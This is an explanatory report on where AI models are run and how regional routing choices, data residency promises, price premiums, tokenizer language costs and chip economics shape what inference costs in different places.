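# Regional prices for AI inference and the governance of where models are offered

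## What does it mean to run an AI model in a region?

AI inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. This happens on specialised chips in data centres, which are subject to the laws of the countries they are in. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions. A region can be a single cluster, such as Amazon's in Frankfurt, or a group of countries, such as the European Union. Customers can often choose which region handles their requests, and that choice can change the price they pay for the same model. Companies and governments also have rules about where models run and who may use them, but these rules do not all define location in the same way.

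Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the life of an AI system into a development phase, when its makers design and train it, and a deployment phase, when many copies of the finished model can run at once. Inference happens during deployment. Both phases use compute, the computing power that AI chips supply. Customers can choose where a model runs because a copy in Virginia and a copy in Frankfurt have the same parameters (the numbers fixed by training), so there is no reason to expect better answers from one than from the other.

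Models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and providers bill by the token. *Data residency*, a guide for customers of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, includes a sample exchange in which a one-line request for a summary uses 25 input tokens and 150 output tokens.

### One request from Nairobi

Suppose an accountant in Nairobi types a question into an office program. The program's maker buys access to Claude through Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The program encrypts the question and sends it to an endpoint, a network address that belongs to one of Amazon's regions, in this case Frankfurt.

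The text leaves Kenya, most likely by undersea cable. *Investigating Web Content Delivery Performance over Starlink* (2025) describes Africa's heavy reliance on a few submarine routes to Europe, which makes connections slow and fragile. Frankfurt is about 6,300 kilometres from Nairobi in a straight line, and northern Virginia about 12,200. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 63 milliseconds or so to Frankfurt and 122 to Virginia, and real paths take longer. The internet-measurement group CAIDA (2026) traced routes from a monitor in Nairobi to addresses around the world on 24 November and recorded a median round trip of about 261 milliseconds, with the fastest tenth under 153. Those addresses were not specifically Amazon's data centres, so the figures describe Nairobi's connections in general rather than the delay to Frankfurt.

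Opening a secure connection takes extra round trips before any text is sent. *Why The Internet in Sub-Saharan Africa Sucks* (2015) put the round trip between Nairobi and the Atlanta servers that then delivered Twitter at 300 milliseconds. The connection needed three round trips, so nearly a second passed before the actual request began. Newer protocols need fewer, and providers also shorten them by answering the connection close to the user. Google Cloud does this on its global endpoints, then processes the request anywhere in the world. According to *Measuring Cloud Latency in Africa*, Amazon had a network entry point in Nairobi when its only African data centres were in South Africa. A nearby entry point removes only part of the delay, because the request must still travel to a distant model. *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (2025) puts the network delay to services such as ChatGPT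 and Claude at anywhere from about 48 milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the provider and the user's location.

The text also doesn't always take a direct route. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on the same type of chip, rented in Texas from two companies. One company sent all the traffic through proxy servers in Virginia, and round trips took 200 to 400 milliseconds. The other provided a direct connection, and round trips took 80 to 100 milliseconds.

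Once the question arrives, the chips process it in two stages, as described in *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026). In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Decode usually takes most of the time. The chips keep intermediate results in memory so that they need not recompute them for every new token. All of this happens at the data centre, so a 150-token answer does not need 150 trips across the Mediterranean, and distance accounts for a smaller share of the total wait as answers get longer.

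Latency is the wait between sending a request and receiving the response. It comes from distance, computation, and queueing for a free chip. Martin and Dogar measured how long a small Claude model took to return its first token, sending very short requests from seven AWS regions to six, over three days in August 2025 and again in January 2026. Across more than 900,000 samples, typical waits were shortest when the request stayed in its own region. But for requests from London, northern Virginia or Oregon, the slowest twentieth had shorter waits when sent to another continent. Network delays had stayed steady, so Martin and Dogar think queueing is the most likely cause, though they could observe the service only from outside.

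When an application chains several models together, each long-distance call adds network delay. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes spoken-advice services that make at least four model calls per question (speech recognition, translation, a language model, and speech synthesis) and struggle to answer in under five seconds. At CAIDA's median, four separate long-distance calls would add about one second of network delay. Whether the models or the network cause most of the delay in these services is an open question.

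Data kept after a request is answered may be stored in a different region from the one that processed the request. One of Amazon's routing options lets it move requests around within Europe, so chips in Stockholm might answer the accountant even though the program addressed Frankfurt. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* explains that stored data stays by default in the region the customer addressed, while prompts and answers may travel. However, if Amazon stores prompts and answers to detect abuse, it stores them in the region that processed the request.

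Other providers also separate storage from processing, though in different ways. Anthropic's own service has separate settings for where inference runs, which can be the United States or worldwide, and where data is stored, which can only be the United States. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten places where eligible organisations can store their content, but only three (Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates) where they can also keep inference. Even then, OpenAI may extract text from an uploaded PDF, route a request or check a login somewhere else. A claim that data stays in Europe may therefore be true only of where it is stored.

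In this example, Amazon bills the program's maker. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains that, with worldwide routing, Amazon charges the rate of the region where the customer sent the request and keeps the activity logs there, wherever the chips were. The company that sends the bill may not be the one that handles the text. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that when Microsoft began general sales of Claude through its Foundry service, European customers got an address in Sweden and a bill from Microsoft, but inference could run anywhere. Anthropic remained the "independent data processor" for their prompts and outputs.

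### The three routing choices

Cloud services offer three levels of control over where requests are processed. AWS's *Regional availability by models* defines them for Bedrock. A customer can keep each request inside one region, let Amazon choose among the regions of a wider geography such as the EU or Japan, or accept global routing, in which Amazon may use any supported commercial region. Inference that a customer restricts to one region or geography is pinned inference, and providers often charge more for it (the regional premium). Google and Microsoft offer much the same choices under other names.

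| Where the chips may be | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | In-Region | Regional endpoint | Standard or Regional Provisioned |
| A group of regions | Geographic cross-Region | Multi-region endpoint | Data Zone |
| Anywhere the provider has capacity | Global cross-Region | Global endpoint | Global Standard or Global Provisioned |

A request that can run in more places can reach more spare capacity. Lyall and Li (2026), in *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI*, compare the options on Google's service. A regional endpoint depends on the capacity of one place but gives nearby users the lowest latency. A global endpoint can fail over to other parts of the world, but its delays are less predictable. On Microsoft's service, global deployments also receive new models first.

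A region's name does not always show where a request may be processed. In May 2026, Microsoft's "European Union" data zone included Norway and Switzerland, which are not in the EU, and Microsoft may add regions without notice. At Amazon, a customer in Sydney can choose a group that covers only Australia or one that spans the Asia-Pacific. Google's descriptions of its regional endpoints are not quite consistent. Lyall and Li, who both work at Google, describe processing that stays in a specific region such as Iowa, but in its general guide, Google Cloud commits only to keeping a request to the Iowa address within the United States.

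Not every model comes with all three choices in every region. Amazon offers all three for Claude Opus 5.5 in northern Virginia. From Frankfurt it offers European or global routing, but not processing in Frankfurt alone. From Cape Town, the only African region in its tables for the Claude 5.5 models, it offers only global routing. A Kenyan company that sends its requests to Cape Town therefore has no guarantee that they will be processed in Africa, and it has to use a region on another continent if it wants any guarantee about location.

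### Four meanings of "where"

Chinese, French and American models now run in the same data centres. One reason is that some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights. Anyone with suitable chips can run these open-weight models. Closed-weight models, which the law firm King & Spalding describes as those whose weights are not publicly available, run only where the developer or its partners put them. In March 2026, AWS's *Regional availability* listed M2.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, in thirteen regions, including Frankfurt.

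Now suppose that the accountant's employer is the Kenyan subsidiary of a Japanese trading group, and that it holds its own Bedrock account and uses M2.1 in Frankfurt. The question "where is this happening?" has four correct answers:

- The server stands in Germany.
- The customer is in Kenya.
- The customer's parent company has its headquarters in Japan.
- The model's developer has its headquarters in China.

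Any of the four can change while the others stay the same. If Amazon ran the request in London, only the server's location would change. If the Japanese group sold its subsidiary to a company in Shenzhen, the accountant's text would still go to the same chips and come back as quickly, but some US rules would now treat the customer as Chinese. Greenberg Traurig report that US Commerce Department guidance from May 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company receiving them is somewhere else.

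Promises about data residency, meaning that data is kept or processed in a given place, cover only the server. They don't cover the other three facts, so a customer who relies on them can still be affected by a foreign law. InfoQ points out that the CLOUD Act, a US law, applies to Anthropic because Anthropic is an American company. A server in Europe would not change that. In the M2.1 example, the company operating the service, Amazon, is also American, although the developer, the server and the customer are not. The operator is often also the developer, but not in this example, so a rule that applies to "the provider" has to specify which of the two it means.

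### Renting chips and buying tokens

The Kenyan firm in this example buys tokens. It sends text, gets text back, and pays according to the amount of text. Amazon chooses the machines, loads the model, keeps it running and shares the capacity among many customers. The firm has no direct access to the chips and can use only the models the service offers.

It could instead rent chips by the hour. The provider then supplies a machine in a known place, and the renter decides whether to run an open-weight model, run a model of its own, or train a new one. The renter also has to do the technical work. The researchers who rented chips in Texas had to build their own encrypted tunnels to the machines and handle connection details that changed from one session to the next. Renters also pay for the chips when they are idle, whereas a buyer of tokens pays only for what it uses.

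Some contracts fall in between. Microsoft sells "provisioned" throughput, a reserved amount of processing capacity for a particular model. The customer pays for the reservation, as a tenant would, but Microsoft still runs the model and the customer gets only the model's output.

Rules treat renting chips and buying tokens differently because the buyer gets different things. A tenant with enough chips can build a new model, or run an existing one with the developer's safeguards removed. A token buyer gets the answers of a model that somebody else controls and can withdraw. The American export rule of November 2026 therefore starts from the hardware. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, describes its subject as remote access to advanced chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the test as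 whether a data centre provides "significant" compute to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. That wording fits a lease of a thousand chips much more easily than a chatbot subscription, even though the chatbot runs on the same kind of chip.

A customer can use an open-weight model through a hosted service or run it itself. The Kenyan firm could close its Bedrock account, rent machines in Frankfurt and run M2.1 from the published weights. All four answers to "where" would stay the same, but Amazon could no longer refuse a request or cut off the model.

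## How much does the price of the same model differ between regions?

Inference pinned to one region usually costs about 10% more per token than global routing. Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral all charge that premium. Cloud companies such as Amazon set their own rates for each region, so their prices are less regular. Prices vary much more between companies that host the same open-weight model, as do token counts between languages. Server location explains little of either difference.

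### What the price lists charge

On 4 November 2026, Anthropic charged 1.1 times its standard rate for inference kept in the United States, on Claude 4.6 and all later models. The multiplier applies to input tokens, output tokens and cached tokens, which are text the model has already processed and the customer can reuse at a discount. Large organisations that use Claude through staff accounts pay the same premium on usage but not on the fee for each seat, according to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*.

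Mistral charges 10% more for an address pinned to Europe or the United States than for its global address, according to its *Regional inference* (August 2026). OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing on models released on or after 5 March 2026, according to *Flagship models*, its price list as of 21 November.

Anthropic and Mistral both charge customers more to fix where a request runs, even when the chosen place is the company's home region. Anthropic is an American company, yet its customers pay more to keep requests in the United States than to let them run in any country. Mistral's customers pay more to stay in the European Union, where Mistral has its headquarters. Two identical requests could run on the same chips in Virginia, and the one restricted to the United States would still cost 10% more. The premium looks more like a charge for limiting the provider's choice of location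 than a measure of local costs. If it measured local costs, Mistral would probably charge different premiums for Europe and America.

The premium is also fairly new. In October 2025, Anthropic described a 10% premium for regional endpoints, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Its own service was global-only at the time and didn't charge the premium. Anthropic has since added the US-only setting, which customers can choose for each request. Older models don't support it and stay at the standard price.

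As of August 2026, AWS has a standard rate for each Bedrock region. Customers pay the rate for the region they send a request to, even if Amazon runs it elsewhere, though for some models global routing costs less per token than routing within a geography. Two customers can therefore pay different prices for work done on the same chips if they send their requests to regions with different rates.

Anthropic's 10% premium doesn't automatically apply when another company sells Claude. Amazon sets the regional prices on Bedrock, and Google sets them for the version of Claude it manages. On Microsoft Foundry, the 10% premium does apply when a customer runs Claude on Microsoft's own cloud and keeps it in the US data zone. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists regional deployments in up to 27 regions. Microsoft prices the global and data-zone versions of a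 model separately.

| Seller | Pinned to | Extra over global routing | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 10%, Claude 4.6 and later | 4 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | A supported region | 10%, models released since 5 March 2026 | 21 November 2026 |
| Mistral | EU or United States | 10% | 11 August 2026 |
| Microsoft, for Claude on its own cloud | US data zone | 10% | 4 November 2026 |
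| AWS | One region or a geography | Depends on the model and the region addressed | 12 August 2026 |

Vercel, an American cloud company, resells access to models from many providers and passes on their regional prices. Its *Regional inference now available on AI Gateway* says the regional rate is "often around 10% above standard". Its *AI Gateway Regional Inference*, updated in September 2026, says one region can cost more than another for the same model. Vercel shows customers each region's price as a percentage above the global price, and some regions cost the same as global routing. In its sample entry, a model that costs $5 per million input tokens globally costs $5.50 in both the EU and the United States.

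Customers who pin their work to a region can lose features as well as pay a premium. Mistral's regional addresses don't support batch processing (bulk work that can wait), stored files or agents, so its regional guarantee doesn't cover work that depends on them. Anthropic does let customers pin batch jobs.

### A monthly bill

Suppose a software company sends 1 billion input tokens and receives 200 million output tokens each month. It buys directly from Anthropic and uses Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With global routing, the monthly bill is:

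- Input: 1,000 million tokens × $8 per million = $8,000
- Output: 200 million tokens × $40 per million = $8,000
- Total: $16,000

If the company keeps all of this inference in the United States, it pays 1.1 times as much, or $17,600 a month. That is $1,600 more a month, or $19,200 more a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same list prices and regional premium, so the same number of tokens would cost the same. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the October rates for the cheaper Claude models.

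| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Global routing | Pinned | Extra per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16,000 | $17,600 | $1,600 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16,000 | $17,600 | $1,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8,000 | $8,800 | $800 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $4,000 | $4,400 | $400 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4,000 | $4,400 | $400 |

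Caching reduces both the bill and the dollar amount of the premium. Suppose that 95% of the input to Fable 5.2 comes from the cache, where it costs $0.20 per million tokens. The global bill falls to $8,590, excluding the charge for writing text to the cache. Pinning still adds 10%, which is now $859, so the company pays a little over half as much for the same guarantee as it would without caching.

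A company pays more to control more of a request's route. Vercel charges nothing extra to pin an individual request, but $0.10 per 1,000 requests to pin all of a team's traffic. By default it can receive requests anywhere, and it charges 5% of the inference cost to receive them in the EU or the United States. If the Fable 5.2 bill came from a million requests, the pinned inference would cost $17,600, the regional address $880 and the team-wide pin $100. The total of $18,580 is about 16% more than the original $16,000.

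These differences matter to a business, but the choice of model can change the bill by more. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, or $20,000 a month for the same usage. A customer who switched to Fable 5.2 and pinned it to the United States would still have paid $2,400 a month less.

Customers who can wait for answers also save more than they would pay to pin requests to a region. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. With global routing, the $16,000 bill would fall to $11,200 or $9,600. OpenAI's fastest service costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. Anthropic takes half off batch jobs, and this discount combines with the regional premium, so a pinned batch job on Opus 5.5 would cost $4,400, compared with $8,000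 for immediate answers with global routing.

These are all list prices. Anthropic negotiates discounts with some large customers, so two companies may pay different prices for the same model in the same region.

### One open-weight model at 21 hosts

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is useful for comparing regional prices because companies from several countries host it. For *How much do tokens really cost?*, Wickham (2026) collected 21 hosts' prices for the model on 3 November from OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers with hosts.

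The model wasn't cheaper when a Chinese company hosted it. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Amazon Bedrock and four other hosts. Alibaba, which is also Chinese, charged 15% more. Smaller companies such as Wafer and Relace charged the least.

The table applies these prices to the same monthly usage as before. The last column is Wickham's estimate for coding agents, which reread the same material many times. Wickham assumes 20 input tokens for each output token and that 95% of the input comes from the cache.

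| Host | Input / output / cached input, per million tokens | Monthly bill without caching | Average per million tokens for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | $0.21 / $9.33 / $0.21 | $2,076 | $0.64 |
| Wafer | $0.28 / $9.60 / $0.13 | $2,200 | $0.59 |
| AkashML | $1.20 / $14.00 / $1.20 | $4,000 | $1.81 |
| Fireworks | $2.10 / $10.50 / $0.21 | $4,200 | $0.79 |
| Amazon Bedrock | $3.00 / $15.00 / $0.30 | $6,000 | $1.13 |
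| Moonshot AI | $3.00 / $15.00 / $0.30 | $6,000 | $1.13 |
| Alibaba | $3.45 / $17.25 / $0.34 | $6,900 | $1.30 |

Without caching, the most expensive host charges more than three times as much as the cheapest, a far bigger gap than the 10% regional premium. The list is by company rather than data centre, so the gap can't be read as a difference between countries. Alibaba has data centres outside China, and an American host can rent chips abroad. A customer who needs a particular location has to ask for it separately. Vercel, for example, uses Kimi K3 to show how a customer can pin a request to the United States.

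Caching changes which host is cheapest. AkashML costs a third less than Moonshot for a customer who never reuses text. But it gives no discount for cached input, so it's the most expensive of the 21 hosts for a coding agent, at $1.81 per million tokens against Moonshot's $1.13.

Speed also affects price. A host can run more requests on each chip at once, which spreads the cost of the chip but makes each customer wait longer. In October, Anthropic charged twice the standard rate for a faster version of Opus 5.5. A host that charges less for Kimi K3 may therefore be selling a slower service, which the price per token doesn't show.

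Numerical precision is harder for a customer to see. A host can store a model's parameters with fewer digits, which saves memory and lets the chips work faster but may make the answers slightly worse. Two hosts can both advertise Kimi K3 while running versions of different quality, so a fair price comparison would also require testing the answers.

Some of the low prices may also be temporary. Wickham suspects that a few of the cheapest hosts are spending investors' money to win customers. Six companies, including Moonshot and Amazon, charge $3 and $15, which is probably a better guide to the normal price.

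### Subscriptions that cost less in some countries

Chatbot subscription prices vary by the country where the customer lives. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Go plan in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, about $4.60 at the time. It charged $8 a month when it launched the plan in the United States in January 2026. It also offered a free first year to customers in India who signed up from November 2025.

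This discount doesn't mean that inference is cheaper in India. OpenAI can serve an Indian subscriber from a data centre in another country, and an American who sends requests to a server in Mumbai doesn't get the Indian price. India also isn't one of the three places where OpenAI lets eligible organisations keep their ChatGPT inference.

It's also hard to turn a subscription into a price per token, because subscribers pay a fixed fee however much they use, up to the plan's limits. Wickham cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 monthly plan can provide between $2,000 and $10,000 worth of tokens at list prices. So the price per token can vary more between two subscribers in the same country than the monthly fee varies between India and America.

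### Languages that need more tokens

A customer's language can affect the bill much more than the server's region. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build the list from a large collection of text, much of it in English, by starting with single letters and repeatedly joining the pieces that most often appear together. Common words end up as one token, while rarer words stay in several pieces.

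Silfverström's company, Klang, sent the same 3,000 sentences in five languages to twelve models from nine developers and counted the tokens billed (*The Nordic token tax*, 2026). Swedish needed 32% to 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish needed up to twice as many as English. For GPT-6.1, for example, "meeting" is one token and the Swedish word "mötet" is two. If the $16,000 monthly bill were for English text, the same work in Swedish would cost $21,120 to $26,880, assuming that input and output tokens increased by the same percentage.

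In October 2026, news reports gave a much larger figure of 17 times. It comes from a study published in September by a research alliance on language fairness in AI. The technology magazine Rest of World reported on the study, and IT之家 (2026) summarised the findings in Chinese in *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍*. The study tested 200 languages, and the figure is the widest gap in token use between any two of them in one model. Among the 20 languages most used on the internet, the most expensive needed between 1.5 and 5 times as many tokens as the cheapest. Most people who use AI in a language other than English therefore face a much smaller penalty than 17 times.

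*The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites research from 2023 that found gaps of up to 15 times between languages in the number of tokens needed for the same text. Since then, developers have released tokenizers with larger vocabularies, and some have much smaller gaps. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models in many languages, compared token counts for similar texts. With Google's tokenizer, no script needed more than 3.4 times as many tokens as English. With the tokenizers of Mistral and the chip company NVIDIA, Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, needed about 13 times as many. A Cambodian company could avoid most of that penalty by switching to a different model, but buying the same model in another region would not help.

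A language's alphabet can affect the price more than its number of speakers does. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, is tokenized fairly efficiently because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Italian and other languages that tokenizers already handle. Many people in India also type Hindi and other languages in Latin letters, often mixed with English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) notes that researchers rarely measure this kind of writing, so figures for Hindi in its own script may not match what Indian users pay.

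These ratios compare each language with English on the same tokenizer, so they can hide a high cost for other languages when English also takes many tokens. *M-GATE* found that Claude 4.7 and 4.8 fit about 3.1 characters of English into a token, while most other models fit between 4.2 and 4.8. The same English text therefore needs roughly 35% to 55% more tokens on those Claude models. Two models with the same price per token can thus cost quite different amounts for the same document.

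The price of the model can outweigh the language penalty. *The African Language Tax* (2026) estimated the yearly cost of a busy chat service under four combinations of tokenizer and price. Amharic, which is widely spoken in Ethiopia and has its own script, cost between 2.5 and 9.7 times as much as English. But the cheapest option for Amharic cost $20,200 a year, while the most expensive option for English cost $182,700. An Ethiopian company that can use the cheaper model would pay far less than an English-language company that needs the expensive one, but still about three times what the cheaper model would cost in English.

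## Why do the prices differ?

Chips make up most of the cost of a token and cost about the same everywhere, so local costs explain only a small part of regional price differences. Electricity can be three times as expensive in one country as in another, but it makes up only a few per cent of the total. How busy the chips are and the cost of borrowing both matter more. Some of the difference may not reflect cost, because a seller can charge more to customers who have no choice about location.

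### What a token costs to produce

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of running a chip, divided by the tokens it serves in that hour:

cost per token = (hardware + finance + building + electricity, per hour) ÷ tokens served per hour

Hardware here means the price of the chip spread over the years it is in use. Finance is the return that lenders and shareholders expect on the money invested in the chip. The building includes the cooling and power equipment. Staff, software and repairs add a little to the cost.

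*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives a simple example of the hourly cost of running a chip. A chip that costs 120,000 yuan (about $17,000) and lasts three years loses about $0.64 of its value every hour. Electricity adds $0.08 and maintenance $0.06, for a total of $0.78 if the chip works around the clock. If it works 70% of the time, each useful hour costs about $1.11. The example leaves out the costs of financing and the building.

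Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, includes both. The model describes 720 chips in a one-megawatt facility, bought with money that costs 11% a year and paid off over four years. Its annual figures work out as follows for each chip-hour:

| Cost | Per chip-hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, building and network, including finance | $2.65 | 87.3% |
| Electricity at $0.07 per kWh | $0.11 | 3.7% |
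| Labour, software and water | $0.27 | 9.0% |
| Total | $3.03 | 100% |

At full speed, each chip could produce about 3.3 million tokens an hour. Only about 1.9 million of those are output that customers will pay for, so a million tokens cost $1.56. Kingsley estimated the chip price rather than getting a quote, and assumed many of the other inputs, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

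To see how much the price of electricity can matter, suppose that a chip and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, and that the data centre has a PUE of 1.2. (PUE, power usage effectiveness, is the site's total electricity use divided by what its computers use.) Each chip-hour then takes 1.2 kilowatt-hours:

- At $0.04 per kWh: 1.2 × $0.04 = $0.048
- At $0.12 per kWh: 1.2 × $0.12 = $0.144
- Gap: $0.096, or about $0.10 per chip-hour

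EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported two mid-October prices for renting an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Tripling the price of electricity would add an amount equal to about 3.5% of the transaction price. The gap between the advertised and transaction prices was about eight times that amount.

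In Kingsley's model, even free electricity would cut the cost of a token by less than 4%. This is a reason to doubt an idea popular in China in early 2026, that the country's cheap electricity and inexpensive open models would make it a large exporter of tokens. *Chinese Token Export* (Weijin, 2026) called the idea a vision rather than a reality.

### A trade model with 85 countries

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) examines whether developing countries with cheap power could earn money by selling compute abroad. Lokshin, a World Bank economist, built what the paper presents as the first formal trade model of compute and calibrated it for 85 countries.

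The model is Ricardian, which means that it explains trade by differences in countries' production costs. Each country can sell only as much as its capacity allows. A buyer looks at the delivered price, which adds latency and a trust premium to the cost of production. Lokshin treats latency as an "iceberg" cost, as if part of the product melted on the way, so inference from far away is worth less to the buyer. The model doesn't apply this cost to training. The trust premium is the extra cost that a buyer attaches to compute from a country whose government or law it distrusts. It depends on both countries, so two buyers can attach different premiums to the same producer. Lokshin also corrects for energy subsidies, so that a country doesn't rank as cheap just because its government pays part of the electricity bill.

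Hardware makes up roughly 90% of the unit cost in the model, and its price is the same worldwide. Production costs therefore differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Suppose hardware costs $2.70 an hour everywhere, and everything else costs $0.10 in one country and $0.55 in another. Non-hardware costs are more than five times as high in the second country, but its total of $3.25 is only 16% above the first country's $2.80.

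Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer, but it has 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity, enough for about 3,600 of the chips in Kingsley's model, and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing economies, and all three rank in the middle on cost.

One explanation is the cost of capital, the average return that a company has to pay its lenders and shareholders. Lokshin compares big cloud companies from rich countries with operators in developing countries that borrow locally. If the local operator's cost of capital is 10 percentage points higher, each GPU-hour (an hour's use of one AI chip) costs about $0.29 more. The spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers is only about a quarter of that, or roughly $0.07.

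Figures from *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a study of how cloud companies bill for AI, give a similar result. The study prices an eight-chip server at $285,000, plus 18% for networking and storage, paid off over five years at 9.33% interest. Raising the rate to 19.33% adds about $0.34 per chip-hour if the chips are always busy. The extra cost depends on who borrows as well as where the building is. An American cloud company building in Kyrgyzstan could avoid much of it by using its own cheaper financing, unless its investors demanded a higher return for the risk of building there.

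The trust premium has an even larger effect. Several developing countries are among the lowest-cost producers before Lokshin adds the premium, but with it they lose nearly all of their potential exports to buyers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A small premium can do this because the cost advantage is also small. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2.00 abroad and $2.24 at home. A buyer whose distrust adds 15% to the foreign price treats it as $2.30 and buys at home.

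The narrow cost spread is the best-supported claim here. Kingsley found a similar share for capital, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) also found that national differences in land and labour costs have little effect, because computing equipment makes up most of the investment and costs about the same worldwide. Tariffs can still raise the price of that equipment in a particular country.

The ranking of individual countries is less certain. According to Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), a World Bank team ran the code and got the same results. That confirms the calculations, but several inputs depend on judgement. Lokshin compiled electricity prices by hand for about 20 countries, estimated each country's data-centre capacity, and scored the quality of each electricity grid.

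The effect on exports is also a prediction of the model, not an observation of buyers turning down cheap offers. Kyrgyzstan's lack of investment fits the prediction, but a weak grid or a shortage of trained staff could also explain it.

### When electricity matters more

*Tokens, Watts, and Geography* (2026) seems to contradict all this. It describes inference as a manufactured good whose marginal cost, the cost of producing a little more, is "dominated by electricity". Since the price of electricity depends on the local grid, the paper sorts places into four tiers. China, the Gulf, the Nordic countries and France are in the top tier, with cheap power and governments that pay for expansion. In the second tier, India, South Korea and Japan have committed large sums, but their grids aren't stable enough to support the investment. In the third, Germany, Britain and part of the United States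 have money but too little power. The last tier includes Siberia, northern Brazil and Canada's hydroelectric regions, which sell some of the world's cheapest electricity to data centres elsewhere.

Both accounts can be right because they apply to different decisions. A company deciding whether to build a data centre has to consider the whole cost, most of which is chips. Once it has bought the chips, that money is spent whether they run or not, so the company only has to decide whether another hour of work will bring in more than it adds to the bills.

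*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that a rack of 72 chips costs about $4.5 million to install in the United States and $190,000 a year to run. Electricity accounts for $105,000, or 55%, of the running cost. If the owner spreads the installation cost over four years, electricity falls to 8% of the total yearly cost, and interest would lower that share further.

Electricity may make up more than 55% of the true marginal cost, because staff and maintenance cost about the same whether or not the chips are busy. But some of the electricity attributed to a request would be used even without it. Kingsley cites measurements in which about half of the energy used for a typical request kept the chip ready rather than producing tokens. This share rose to 79% when there were few requests and the answers were short.

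The marginal cost also depends on what else the chip could be doing. If it would otherwise sit idle, an extra hour of work costs the owner little more than the electricity. If another customer would rent it for $2.74, using it for your request costs the owner $2.74 in lost income, which economists call the opportunity cost. When chips are scarce, this is far larger than the power bill. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) likewise found that, across different ways of powering American data centres, the value of having the chips running sooner outweighed differences in the cost of energy.

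Chips became less scarce towards the end of 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of servers in November. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who thought some AI startups had rented more than they could use. As rents fall, the opportunity cost falls too, and electricity matters more to the decision. In a severe glut, owners with expensive power would switch off first. In the earlier example, the site that pays $0.12 per kWh would lose money on any chip-hour that brought in less than $0.144, while the site that pays $0.04 could keep running until the price fell to $0.048.

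In October, a chip-hour rented for $2.74, about 19 times the cost of electricity at the more expensive site. Rents would have to fall to about $0.29 before electricity made up half the price there. *Tokens, Watts, and Geography* is right that electricity is the cost that changes when a chip does more work, but electricity didn't determine the price. It could in some places if the glut lasted, although companies would then stop buying chips until rents rose enough to pay for new ones.

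### Chips that wait for customers

Tokens served per hour, the denominator of the cost formula, can change the result much more than electricity does. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, a chip that is busy 90% of the time costs $1.90 per useful hour before electricity, compared with $3.40 for one that is busy 50% of the time. The $1.50 difference is about fifteen times the electricity gap in the earlier example.

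Chips sit idle partly because a data centre that serves one part of the world gets fewer requests at night. Its owner needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, and keeps some free for sudden bursts of requests. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) points out that queues get longer as chips get busier, so the fullest data centre isn't necessarily the cheapest way to provide a good service.

In Kingsley's model, customers get only 59.6% of the output the chips could produce at full speed. Of the 40.4 percentage points lost, 15.0 come from idle chips and 10.2 from capacity reserved for bursts of demand. The rest comes from small or awkward batches of work, maintenance, and answers that arrive too late or aren't good enough. If the chips were idle 30% of the time instead of 15%, each token would cost 21% more. Raising the price of electricity from $0.04 to $0.12 in the same model adds only about 4% to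 the cost of each token.

Combining customers whose demand peaks at different times reduces both losses. Kingsley assumes that pooling *n* equal groups of customers multiplies the idle share and the reserve by:

√((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

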